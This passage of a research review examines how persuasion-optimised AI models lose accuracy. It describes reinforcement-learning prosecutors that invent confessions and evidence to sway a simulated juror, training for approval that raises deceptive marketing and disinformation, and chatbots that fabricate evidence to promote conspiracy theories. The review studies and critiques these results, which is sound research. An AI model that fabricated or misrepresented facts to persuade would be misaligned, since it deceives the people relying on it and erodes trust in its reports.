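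By a rough calculation, the extra claims account for a little over a third of the accuracy gap between the two releases. When the older release went from 2.9 to 10.9 claims, its accuracy share fell by 5.1 points, or about 0.64 points per claim. At that rate, going from 2.9 to 9.4 claims would lower accuracy by about 4 points, but the newer release was 11 points less accurate than the older one with the same seven prompts. Something else in the newer release's post-training accounts for the rest of the gap.

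The information prompt might also lower accuracy even in the first few claims, because it asks for facts that the listener probably hasn't heard, and models are most likely to get obscure facts wrong. If the fact-checker is biased against obscure claims, that could also account for some of the measured drop. Testing a prompt that asks for many well-known facts would show how much of the drop comes from obscurity and how much from the number of claims.

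### Rewards that ignore truth

Selection could lower accuracy too, because the reward model's score doesn't measure whether a reply is true. If the model predicts that a reply with a striking but false statistic will be the most persuasive of twelve candidates, the participant sees that reply.

The 2.22-point drop in the open models' accuracy fits this explanation, but the reward model could also have caused it just by choosing replies with more factual claims, without preferring false ones. It added 1.15 claims per conversation. Suppose the open models made five claims per conversation without it and 75% were accurate. If the added claims were 63% accurate and the original ones stayed the same, the share of accurate claims would fall by about 2.2 points. If that is what happened, selection and running out of reliable facts are parts of the same process, because the reward model favours long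 lists of claims and the language model fills them with less reliable ones.

Commercial developers also train their models on rewards, often based on which replies people prefer. People might prefer replies that give specific figures over replies that admit uncertainty, which could make a model both more persuasive and less accurate. The newer GPT-4o might be an example, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about its post-training to tell. "Unseen developer choices" is a weak explanation by itself because it doesn't identify a specific cause and would fit almost any result as well as it fits the gap between the GPT-4o releases, the errors of GPT-4.5 and the poor results of Grok-3.

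### Data that would separate the explanations

The team has rated every claim and knows which message each came from, so it already has some of the data that would help distinguish two explanations. If models run out of reliable facts, claims late in a conversation should be less accurate than early ones, and the decline should be steeper in conversations with more claims. If post-training has made a model more likely to state things it has low confidence in, its accuracy should be low from the first message.

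Researchers could also ask the same model about each false claim in a neutral conversation. If the model made the claim because it had run out of reliable facts, it would usually still give the wrong answer, because it never learned the right one. If it gave the right answer or said it didn't know, it would have had better information than it used when trying to persuade. This test would be cheap because it needs no human participants.

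The team could test the effect of selection by fact-checking the replies that the reward model rejected, at least eleven per turn. If the chosen replies are less accurate than rejected replies with the same number of claims, the reward model favours false claims. If accuracy differs only because the chosen replies contain more claims, the reward model favours quantity, and the errors result from that.

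Developer choices are the hardest to study from outside. The most informative comparison would test one pre-trained model at successive stages of post-training, using the same persuasion prompt each time. Outsiders can do this with open models whose developers publish the intermediate versions, but only OpenAI could do it for GPT-4o.

### Accuracy among the models of 2026

The newest accuracy results come from the study that compared AI models with expert human persuaders. In its experiments on political opinions, every model had the information prompt and argued about the same ten issues. The models averaged about 37 claims per conversation, slightly more than Grok-3 made with the same prompt in 2025. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report that accuracy "varied widely" between models, with some more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less accurate. The per-model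 figures are in a supplementary chart, and the main text gives none for individual models or the human groups.

Because the prompt and the issues were the same, most of this variation must come from the models. That variation would be hard to explain if making more claims always reduced accuracy. Debaters made only three to five claims per conversation, so a model that made several times as many and was still more accurate can't have run out of reliable facts very early.

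The figure of 37 claims is an average over all the models, and the accurate ones may have made fewer claims than the others. The human persuaders' accuracy is unknown, and they may have made many errors themselves. The 2026 figures can't be compared directly with those from 2025 because the issues were different.

The main text also doesn't report whether the more persuasive models were the less accurate ones. If Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive of them, was also among the most accurate, that would be the best evidence so far that developers can make a model highly persuasive without losing accuracy. If it was among the least accurate, the 2026 results would resemble those for the OpenAI models in 2025.

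## What reinforcement learning for belief change does to honesty

The reward model in the *Science* study only chose among replies that a language model had already written. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's own parameters. The model attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score measures only how far a listener's opinion moved, training favours persuasive replies whether or not they are accurate.

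In October 2026, Wei, Desai and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Princeton University tested how reinforcement learning for belief change affects honesty. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, they trained small models to persuade a juror in historical criminal trials and counted the evidence the models made up.

### Trials with a fixed list of evidence

Invented evidence is easier to detect in a trial with a fixed list of evidence than in a political argument, where a model can cite anything and a fact-checker has to check each claim against outside sources. Any witness or document that isn't on the trial's list is invented. The trials came from a dataset that Cheng, Shen and colleagues built for *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) by turning the published proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's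 central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913 into lists of separate items of evidence. Wei and colleagues used 1,121 trials for training and kept 100 for testing.

One model plays the prosecutor. It sees a description of the charge and the full list of evidence, and its instructions are to make a conviction as likely as possible and to be honest about what it presents. A second model plays the juror and sees the charge but not the evidence list. In each of three rounds, the prosecutor writes about 500 words and the juror replies with its probability that the defendant is guilty.

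The model that plays the juror is also the auditor, and in that role it sees the list and checks the prosecutor's arguments against it. The auditor counts a claim as fabricated if it introduces a specific new fact, such as a named witness, document, date or number, that appears in neither the list nor the charge description. Far-fetched conclusions from real evidence don't count, and neither do doubtful cases. The auditor counts distortions of real items separately, as misrepresentation.

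Doctoral students reviewed the auditor's verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them. This check is weaker than it looks because the reviewers started from the auditor's answers, and because the games came only from models before reinforcement learning and models trained with a penalty for dishonesty. None came from the models that fabricated the most evidence.

### The reward

The reward for a complete game, τ, is:

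r(τ) = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 × r_f(τ)

Here μ₀ is the juror's probability of guilt before the game, μ₃ is the probability after the third round, and r_f is a score for writing in the required format. A prosecutor that moves the juror from 0.10 to 0.80 earns 0.70 plus a small bonus for format. The reward does not depend on whether the arguments were true.

Wei and colleagues used two kinds of juror. The neutral one starts with a 0.5 probability of guilt, and the stubborn one starts at 0.1 and has instructions to demand overwhelming proof. Both are supposed to update by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of guilt by the strength of the evidence. The stubborn juror starts at odds of 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so it needs evidence nine times as strong to reach the same final belief.

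The prosecutors were Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a larger Qwen model played the juror. Over 100 training steps against the stubborn juror, the average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. These are changes in the juror model's stated probability and can't be compared with the percentage points measured in people. The largest possible shift was 0.9, and with both prosecutors the juror ended up about 96% sure of guilt on average.

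### Evidence made up to order

Before training, the prosecutors made up about one claim per game against the stubborn juror. After training, they made up more than six, and nearly every game contained at least one fabrication, compared with 73% of games against the neutral juror. The juror who was harder to persuade therefore led to more fabrication, as one would expect if the real evidence was often too weak to earn much reward.

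In one case, George Ackerman and David Gutteridge stood accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. In the first round, the trained Qwen3-4B, acting as prosecutor, relied mostly on the record, and the juror's probability of guilt rose from 10% to 45%. The juror replied that the case still lacked an eyewitness to the theft or a confession. In the second round, the prosecutor filled these gaps by inventing a handwritten confession beginning "I took the clothes" and a surveillance video from a public house, although the trial took place before 1914.

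After the Old Bailey training, both models also fabricated substantially more in two settings where they had not trained, and Qwen3-8B's count of fabrications more than doubled. Both settings come from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). In one, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house with known features, such as a garage or a basement. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient using five claims about energy levels, three true and two false. The evidence from the nutrition setting is thin, because its 28 games are all combinations of the same five claims.

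Like the accuracy share, a count of invented claims misses misleading selection, such as a prosecutor leaving out all the evidence that favours the defence. Abdulhai and colleagues compared measures of deception with people's ratings of the same dialogues. The number of falsehoods correlated with the ratings at 0.61, while a measure of how far the listener's beliefs ended up from the truth correlated more strongly, at 0.79.

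### Which strategies earned the reward

The models might have learned to fabricate because dishonesty is unusually persuasive, or because it is one of many strategies that work. To find out which, Wei and colleagues used a list of 42 persuasion strategies, classing 31 as aligned (legitimate) and 11 as misaligned. Some misaligned strategies distort the facts, such as false information and misrepresentation. Others are coercive, such as threats and "belief coercion" (telling the juror what probability to hold).

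The researchers collected 8,800 games in which the two models argued the 100 test trials under different prompts, some of which allowed only one named strategy. The auditor recorded which strategies appeared in each game. Some trials have stronger evidence and some prompts produce better arguments, so a simple correlation between a strategy and the juror's final belief would be misleading. The researchers therefore removed the average effect of each trial and of each combination of model and prompt from both the final belief and the record of strategies, then correlated what was left.

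Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest positive correlations with the juror's belief, and training increased these strategies most. Honest methods were also associated with larger belief shifts, including logical appeal (arguing by reasoning) and anchoring (using the first piece of information as a reference point). The reward reinforced both kinds of strategy without distinguishing between them. Training produced a mixture that included a lot of fabrication, perhaps because inventing a confession is easier than making a better argument from weak evidence.

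These are still correlations. A prosecutor may fabricate more when the juror resists, which would make fabrication look less effective than it is. "Aligned" is also a generous label, since the 31 strategies include time pressure, appeals to guilt or fear, and exploiting confirmation bias.

### Deception or error

When a model presents a false claim, Wei and colleagues call it deception if the model recognises that the claim is false, and hallucination if the model has lost track of what the evidence contains. They collected fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training and asked the models at each stage whether each claim was a true fact about the case.

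The researchers asked in two ways. In the first, they gave the model the case and the evidence list outside any trial. In the second, they replayed the trial up to the turn before the fabrication, and the judge interrupted with a question that the prosecutor had to answer truthfully.

The models recognised fabrications from late in training more easily than early ones, which fits the shift from small embellishments to invented videos. But as training went on, they became worse at recognising any given set of fabrications, and accepted more of them as true when playing the prosecutor. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrication comes from error rather than deliberate deception.

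The part of the test that replays the trial can't fully support this conclusion. A model trained to convince the judge may say its invented note is real because it fails to recognise the invention, or because it is still deceiving. The question asked outside the trial is less ambiguous, but every claim in this test was fabricated, so a model that had drifted towards answering "true" to everything would appear to have lost the ability to tell real evidence from invented evidence. Including real evidence among the questions would have separated these two possibilities.

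### Four remedies

As a first remedy, the researchers added guidance to the prompt that defined all 42 strategies and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. As a second, before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned each model on clean demonstrations, which were 614 games in which the auditor had found no misaligned strategy. The demonstrations came either from the model itself or from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini.

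The third remedy changed the reward by subtracting 0.3 for every misaligned strategy that the auditor found:

r(τ) = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 × r_f(τ) − 0.3 × (number of misaligned strategies used)

The table gives the change in the number of misaligned strategies per game. The two penalty rows also include the guidance.

| Remedy | When measured | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | before reinforcement learning | −6.2% | −13.8% |
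| Guidance and the model's own clean games | before reinforcement learning | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | before reinforcement learning | −45.1% | −16.4% |
| Penalty | after 200 steps | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| Penalty and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | after 200 steps | −72.1% | −60.5% |

The effects of guidance and demonstrations faded quickly once the models trained on the original reward. Models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better aligned than the others, but they too returned to misaligned strategies. In one assault case, Qwen3-4B's written reasoning listed the forbidden strategies it would avoid, including false claims. Its argument then cited a nonexistent threatening letter, dated two days before the assault but described as "just one week before".

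The penalty's effect lasted because it changed what was rewarded, but it also limited the gains in persuasiveness. With guidance and the penalty, the belief shift grew by 27% for Qwen3-4B and 26% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 76% and 132% after training on belief change alone. Adding demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, brought the gains up to 31% and 48.5%. This combination gave the best trade-off, comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 on the same task. The pattern was similar for Qwen3-14B and when DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the juror.

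Most of the reduction came from coercive strategies, while distortion was harder to remove. One reason may be that the penalty is 0.3 per game whether the game contains one fabricated claim or ten, so fabrications after the first add no penalty. Even the first can raise the total reward, since an invented confession that moves the juror from 0.45 to 0.90 earns 0.45 and loses 0.3. A penalty for each fabricated claim would remove this incentive, but the study did not test one.

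The same model played the juror, applied the penalty and measured the results. A prosecutor trained this way can learn to avoid what that model detects without becoming more honest. A human check of some penalised models after 100 steps found good agreement, which makes such evasion less likely but doesn't rule it out after 200 steps.

The fourth remedy was to train the models to detect fabrications. The researchers mixed invented claims with real evidence, real evidence with one detail changed, and paraphrases of real evidence, so that the models could not rely on length or style. The models became almost perfect at telling true from false, but still used nearly as many misaligned strategies per game as models without this training. Penalised models used far fewer but were no better at detecting fabrications.

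After this training, the models could recognise their fabrications when asked, but they still made them. This suggests that they weren't fabricating mainly because they couldn't tell what was in the evidence, since better detection should then have made them more honest. By the study's own definitions, much of the remaining fabrication was deception rather than error. It's possible, though, that a model can correctly answer a question about a claim without using that knowledge while it writes.

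### The juror is a model

The study's main weakness, which Wei and colleagues acknowledge, is that no person took part as a juror. The juror's instructions make this more serious. The juror was told that the prosecutor may reveal only part of the evidence, but that what it reveals "is always true", so it had no reason to doubt the handwritten note or the video.

Suppose half of guilty defendants confess in writing, and only 0.5% of innocent ones do. A juror who starts at 10% and trusts the prosecutor completely should move to 92% on hearing of a confession. But if the juror knows that the prosecutor invents a confession in half of the cases that lack one, hearing of a confession should move the juror only to 14%. Fabrication is the best strategy in the first case and gains the prosecutor almost nothing in the second. In a real courtroom, a defence lawyer could also ask to see the written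 confession.

Real jurors don't follow Bayes' rule closely either. Cheng and colleagues use several formulas for how people depart from it, including one by the economist David Grether:

posterior odds = (strength of evidence)^β × (prior odds)^α

Bayes' rule is the case where α and β are both 1. A person with a β of 0.5 under-reacts to evidence, so the trusted confession in the example would move them from 10% to 53% instead of 92%. Cheng and colleagues found that large models could imitate such rules when a prompt described them, while small ones mostly failed without extra training. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes another kind of simulated listener, which splits each message into separate claims, updates a network of linked beliefs and then writes a reply. Nobody appears to have repeated the Old Bailey training with listeners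 like these.

Model listeners also react differently from people to the same arguments. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used posts from a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes it. They showed eight language models 3,016 pairs of replies, only one of which had changed the poster's mind, and asked about each reply separately. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some error is unavoidable, because a poster's reaction depends on much that the post doesn't reveal. But the models agreed with each other much more than with the people, so they share tendencies that people lack. They gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility, such as expertise and authoritative sources, the kind of detail that the trained prosecutors invented.

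Models may also be easier to persuade. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy on a difficult knowledge exam fell from 56% to 27% after three turns of misleading persuasion.

Belief coercion may work only on language models. Telling a juror that the evidence "pushes the probability of guilt to over 90%" could influence a model that has to output a number, but a person might well find it odd or annoying. The rise from one fabrication to six is a poor guide to how much a model would lie after training on real people. The main finding depends less on the simulated juror, because any reward that ignores truth will reinforce a false claim whenever the listener believes it. Reinforcement learning also needs many conversations, so a developer who trains for persuasion would probably use simulated listeners too, and the model would learn whatever works on them. Using human judges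 doesn't remove the problem, because research on training with human approval, in tasks with known answers, has found that people also reward convincing errors.

### Competing for customers, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in settings closer to business and politics. The models wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories, with instructions to stay faithful to the source material. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, who chose between two versions of each text. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the models to imitate the winning versions. The other, text feedback, also taught them to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the texts for problems such as misrepresentation or figures that weren't in the source.

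The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and similar pairs of figures for elections and social media. The "sales" figure means that simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch about 56.3% of the time instead of 50%, not that sales grew by 6.3%. The abstract also combines results from different models and training methods, as the study's tables show.

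| Task | Gain in win rate in the abstract (points) | Rise in harm in the abstract | Rise in harm for the same model and method as the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3 (Llama, rejection fine-tuning) | misrepresentation +14.0% (Llama, text feedback) | +5.7% |
| Elections | 4.9 (Llama, text feedback) | disinformation +22.3%, populism +12.5% (Qwen, rejection fine-tuning) | +26.2%, +8.5% |
| Social media | 7.5 (Qwen, text feedback) | disinformation +188.6% (Qwen, text feedback) | +188.6% |

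The percentages are relative, and some of the starting rates are low. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation is an increase from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more in 1,024. In two of the three runs of the check, the rate was 2.54% both before and after training, so the whole rise comes from the third. The social media figure for Qwen is more reliable. Its share of posts with unsupported numbers rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, and the three runs agreed closely. But Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

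El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and type of area, instead of by a biography. On average, populist language and misrepresentation still increased, election disinformation didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Whether training for approval made these models less honest therefore depended on the model, the task and the audience.

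Two differences could explain why the Old Bailey results are much more dramatic. The Old Bailey juror required proof but believed any evidence it heard, so the prosecutor needed facts and faced no penalty for inventing them. A shopper choosing between two descriptions of a watch strap may respond to tone as much as to facts. Training in the shopping study was also lighter, since each model made a single pass through the winning examples.

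El and Zou also tested one of their results on people by showing 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation. The reported significance test understates the uncertainty because each participant made many choices. Still, in this case an advantage learned from a simulated audience carried over to real readers. Little of that advantage can have come from deception, because the check found misrepresentation in only 0.3% more pitches after training. Even if those pitches had won every comparison, they would account for less than 0.2 of the 6.2 points above an even split.

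## Whether false claims persuade as well as true ones

Models that present many facts get more of them wrong, and models trained only to shift belief invent evidence. Neither finding shows that the false claims contribute to the persuasion. A false claim might persuade more than a true one in its place, less, or just as much. Whether a true conclusion is easier to argue for than a false one is a separate question, because someone can defend the moon landing with an invented quotation from an astronaut, or deny it using only accurate facts about how odd the photographs look.

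### Adding falsehoods to an argument

In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama-3.1-405B to fabricate information, a direct test of whether more false claims make a model more persuasive. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, but the model did not become significantly more persuasive.

The instruction to lie added too few false claims to show much about whether they persuade as well as true ones. If a conversation contains ten claims, an increase of 2.51 points amounts to one extra false claim in every four conversations. Even if false claims were twice as persuasive as true ones, at 0.60 pp each instead of the study's average of 0.30 pp, replacing one true claim with a false one in every four conversations would add less than 0.1 pp on average, which an experiment of this size could not detect. The result does rule out a large gain in persuasion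 from telling a model to lie.

A second analysis covers all the conditions in the study. Once the researchers held the total number of claims fixed, they found no link between the number of inaccurate claims and persuasion. This is easy to misread as evidence that false claims don't persuade. Suppose that each accurate claim adds *a* points of persuasion and each inaccurate claim adds *f* points. With A accurate and F inaccurate claims, and a total of N = A + F, the effect is:

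effect = a × A + f × F = a × N + (f − a) × F

With N held fixed, the link between F and persuasion is therefore the difference between *f* and *a*. If that difference is zero, true and false claims persuade equally well, so a conversation with 20 true claims and 5 false ones would persuade about as well as one with 25 true claims.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' 2026 comparison of AI with expert human persuaders supports the same conclusion. The number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, but the number of accurate claims explained 75%. If listeners had ignored or discounted the false claims, leaving them out should have improved the prediction, or at least not harmed it.

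This evidence is weaker than the gap between 0.89 and 0.75 suggests, because nobody assigned accuracy at random and one or two unusual conditions out of 13 could produce the gap. The number of claims may also be a stand-in for something else, such as reply length. If length is what persuades, a count of all claims would predict persuasion better than a count of accurate ones because it tracks length more closely, even if listeners ignored the individual claims. Grok-3's poor results in the *Science* study also show that making many false claims doesn't guarantee success.

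### What listeners notice

False claims can persuade as well as true ones only if people fail to spot them. After each conversation, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Inaccuracy accounted for only about a quarter of one percent of the variation in how deceived people felt.

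Errors by the automatic fact-checker would weaken the measured correlation, but not enough to matter. Even if half the variation in its accuracy scores were noise, the true correlation would be only about 0.07. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Some of this is unsurprising, since few people know offhand whether a figure about rail punctuality is right, and most of the participants don't closely follow the policies they were discussing. People might be better at spotting false claims on subjects they know something about, or when the conclusion is implausible.

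### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, directly tested whether AI can persuade people of implausible conclusions, in four experiments with 3,996 American participants. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating fell between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each one to talk with a model that argued either for or against the theory.

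Choosing undecided people makes the comparison fair. Believers and sceptics differ in many ways, so a study that argued for a theory to sceptics and against it to believers could not separate those differences from the effect of the argument. An automatic check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for something untrue.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used GPT-4o as OpenAI released it. In both, the model was allowed to invent evidence. The third used the released version with an instruction to make only accurate claims.

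| GPT-4o version | Participants | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for / against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| As released | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| As released, accurate claims only | 818 | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

In the first experiment, the 1.5-point difference between the two sides could easily be chance (interval −0.95 to 4.01), and so could the difference in the second. In the second experiment, OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference to whether the model would promote a theory, and it tried to in 97% of conversations. "False" here means a score below 40 out of 100 from a web-searching model, so these shares aren't comparable with the accuracy shares in the *Science* study, which used a different checker and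 a cutoff of 50.

None of the experiments had a control group that discussed an unrelated topic. Costello and colleagues left one out because earlier work had found almost no change in such groups. In *Just the Facts*, the earlier study of conspiracy theories, belief fell by 1.4 points after an unrelated chat. If the same drift happened here, the model itself raised belief by 15.0 points and lowered it by 10.7 in the first experiment, which would widen the false side's lead. But the drift may well be smaller here, because the earlier participants started out as believers and had more room to fall.

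The averages also don't show how many people changed their minds by a large amount. Arguing against a theory shifted 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguing in favor of one. Promotion persuaded many people that a theory might be partly true, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon it. This is some evidence that truth has an advantage when people change their minds completely, though the researchers looked for the pattern only after seeing the data.

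Participants did not penalize the model for its false claims. In the first experiment, they rated the model that argued for the theory as giving more new information (6.15 out of 10, compared with 5.14) and stronger arguments (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84). They rated the two models as about equally unbiased. Part of the reason may be that participants were relieved to hear agreement, since everyone had picked a theory that they found partly believable. But when the researchers pooled the conversations from all four experiments in which the model argued its assigned side, participants gave higher ratings to the model that argued against the theory.

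### Requiring accurate claims

The third experiment added what the researchers call a truth constraint. The prompt told the model to always use accurate arguments and to aim for both factual accuracy and persuasion. It no longer gave the model permission to invent evidence.

The constraint cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory to 4.6 points, 38% of the same model's effect without the constraint. Arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points, which was 85% of the effect without the constraint and not distinguishable from the earlier results.

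Under the constraint, the model was less effective at promoting false theories for two reasons. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so. It often started to lay out the accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the other 85%, the model argued for the theory but raised belief by only about 7.6 points, 64% of the effect it had without the constraint.

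Judging by Costello and colleagues' figures, weaker arguments account for about 4.3 points of the fall from 11.9 to 4.6, and the model changing sides accounts for about 3.0. That is a more even split than their own explanation, which attributes the loss largely to the model changing sides.

The number of concrete, checkable claims per conversation barely changed, from 12.6 to 12.0 on average across both sides, yet persuasion on the false side fell steeply. As in the disclosure experiment, the number of claims can't be all that matters. One possible explanation for both this result and the policy experiments is that listeners can't tell a false claim from a true one, but do respond to how strongly it supports the conclusion. A model allowed to invent evidence can choose the strongest claim it can come up with. If it can use only accurate claims to argue that the government sprays chemtrails,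 it is left with facts that merely hint at it.

Requiring accuracy therefore reduces a model's persuasiveness only a little when the position is true and a great deal when it is false. A model arguing against chemtrails has plenty of accurate evidence, such as how aircraft exhaust forms ice crystals, so it loses very little if it can't make things up. Most of the political positions in the *Science* study, such as nationalising the railways, are neither true nor false. For these, the effect of requiring accuracy should depend on how much strong, accurate evidence each side has, and the side with less would lose the most persuasiveness.

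The constraint does not stop a model from misleading people with true statements, which the researchers call paltering. Even without the constraint, most of the claims the models made for the theories were accurate. In the second experiment, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average. A model can palter by selecting facts one-sidedly or by placing two true facts side by side so that they imply a false link.

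The constrained model shifted beliefs by only 7.6 points when it argued for the theory, which is less than expected if accurate conversations shifted them by 11.5 points in the second experiment. Perhaps the most accurate conversations concerned theories with some real support, such as the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. The constraint may also have made the model hedge and concede more in general. The study can't separate these explanations.

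Each experiment recruited its own participants, so comparisons between them need some caution. People in the third experiment averaged 48 years old, about 11 years younger than in the second. Age did not predict how easily people were persuaded, but the samples may have differed in ways that weren't measured. The team also didn't preregister the third experiment separately. Even so, the fall from 11.9 to 4.6 points is too large for the change of sample to explain, and the result on the true side shows no general loss of persuasiveness.

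The constraint worked only because GPT-4o could distinguish its false claims from its true ones. A few lines of instruction cut the false share of its claims for the theories from 22.8% to 5.9%, so most of the falsehoods in the second experiment must have been deliberate inventions, which the prompt allowed, and not mistakes. An instruction like this would do less for a model that has run out of facts and can't detect when it is guessing.

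### Models that won't argue the false side

The fourth experiment, with 1,272 participants, used four newer models in the form their makers released. All were allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to argue for the conspiracy theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
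|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%, so the people it was supposed to convince ended up 14 points less convinced. It behaved as if it were under the truth constraint, though nobody had asked it to, which shows that a developer can build such behaviour into a capable model. The other three companies' models went along with the request, so a person who wanted to promote a theory could use one of those.

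Among the three models that complied, those that made fewer false claims persuaded more. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in many other ways, including how often they argued the assigned side. Still, these results don't suggest that making more false claims makes a model more persuasive. Claude Opus 4.6 made mostly accurate claims and raised belief in conspiracy theories by 23 points.

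The true side had no consistent advantage among these three models either. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 17.1 points with Claude, 18.5 with Grok and 25.3 with Gemini.

### Corrections and public posts

Every participant whose model had argued for a theory got a correction before leaving. The researchers told them the AI had probably given them false information. Then a new instance of GPT-4o, which could read the whole earlier conversation, rebutted each false claim and discussed it with them.

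In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it started. In the second, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the start. In the fourth, people who had heard the case against a theory also had a corrective conversation, and their belief stayed low. The corrective conversation therefore didn't simply reverse whatever change the first conversation had produced.

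These corrections happened under ideal conditions. They came within minutes, covered exactly the claims the person had heard, and began with an admission of deception, which alone may have produced much of the effect. Someone misled by a chatbot at home gets no such admission and may never meet a rebuttal. The studies also didn't measure whether the corrected beliefs lasted.

The fourth experiment showed a clearer advantage for truth in what people said they would share. Participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to publish it. After the model argued against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.2. Arguing for the theory had much less effect. Even Claude, the most persuasive model, raised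 the share who would publish a supporting post by only 8.8 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect, because posting something false can damage their reputation. Costello and colleagues conclude that truth may have the advantage wherever persuasive bots argue both sides, but they base this on what people said they would post, and nobody actually posted anything.

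### Assistants that are consistently wrong

All these experiments put people in a single conversation with a stranger. Someone who uses the same assistant every day could learn that it's unreliable and stop believing it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn this, in four experiments with 123, 128, 420 and 386 participants.

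The participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. Then they discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned. Over the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how many people switched to its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

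| Last question | Feedback | Switched, adviser always right before | Switched, adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the person was unsure of (experiment 1) | yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the person was unsure of (experiment 2) | no | 90% | 89% |
| One the person was sure of and had right (experiment 3) | yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the person was sure of and had right (experiment 3) | no | 38% | 48% |

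With feedback, a bad record cut the adviser's influence by about a third when people were unsure and by about two thirds when they were confident. Without feedback, it made no detectable difference. Even after watching the adviser fail four times in a row, people followed it 61% of the time on a question they were unsure about. About 40% would have switched by guessing alone, so the adviser still had some influence.

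The samples behind these percentages are small. The first row compares 40 people with 36, and the third compares about 50 with about 50. By a rough calculation, the drop in influence could be anywhere from 17 to 51 points in the first experiment and from 29 to 63 in the third. The evidence that feedback matters is stronger than the evidence for how much it matters, because the third experiment assigned feedback at random and found the same pattern as the first two. The null result without feedback is less certain. In the second experiment nearly everybody switched, which left little room for a difference, and in the third the adviser with the bad record could have been as much as 10 points less persuasive without the experiment detecting it.

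A later experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave people feedback throughout. At the first disagreement, before either adviser had a track record, 83% of people sided with the model and 50% with the human. On the last question, a model that had been right every time persuaded 90% of people, and one that had been right only half the time persuaded 55%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in an AI and lose it when they learn of its mistakes, rather than building trust gradually.

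In the first experiment, most participants followed an adviser that was always wrong, even though they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 and estimated quite well how often it had erred. GPT-4.5 had instructions to argue for the wrong answer, but participants couldn't tell whether it was mistaken or misleading them on purpose.

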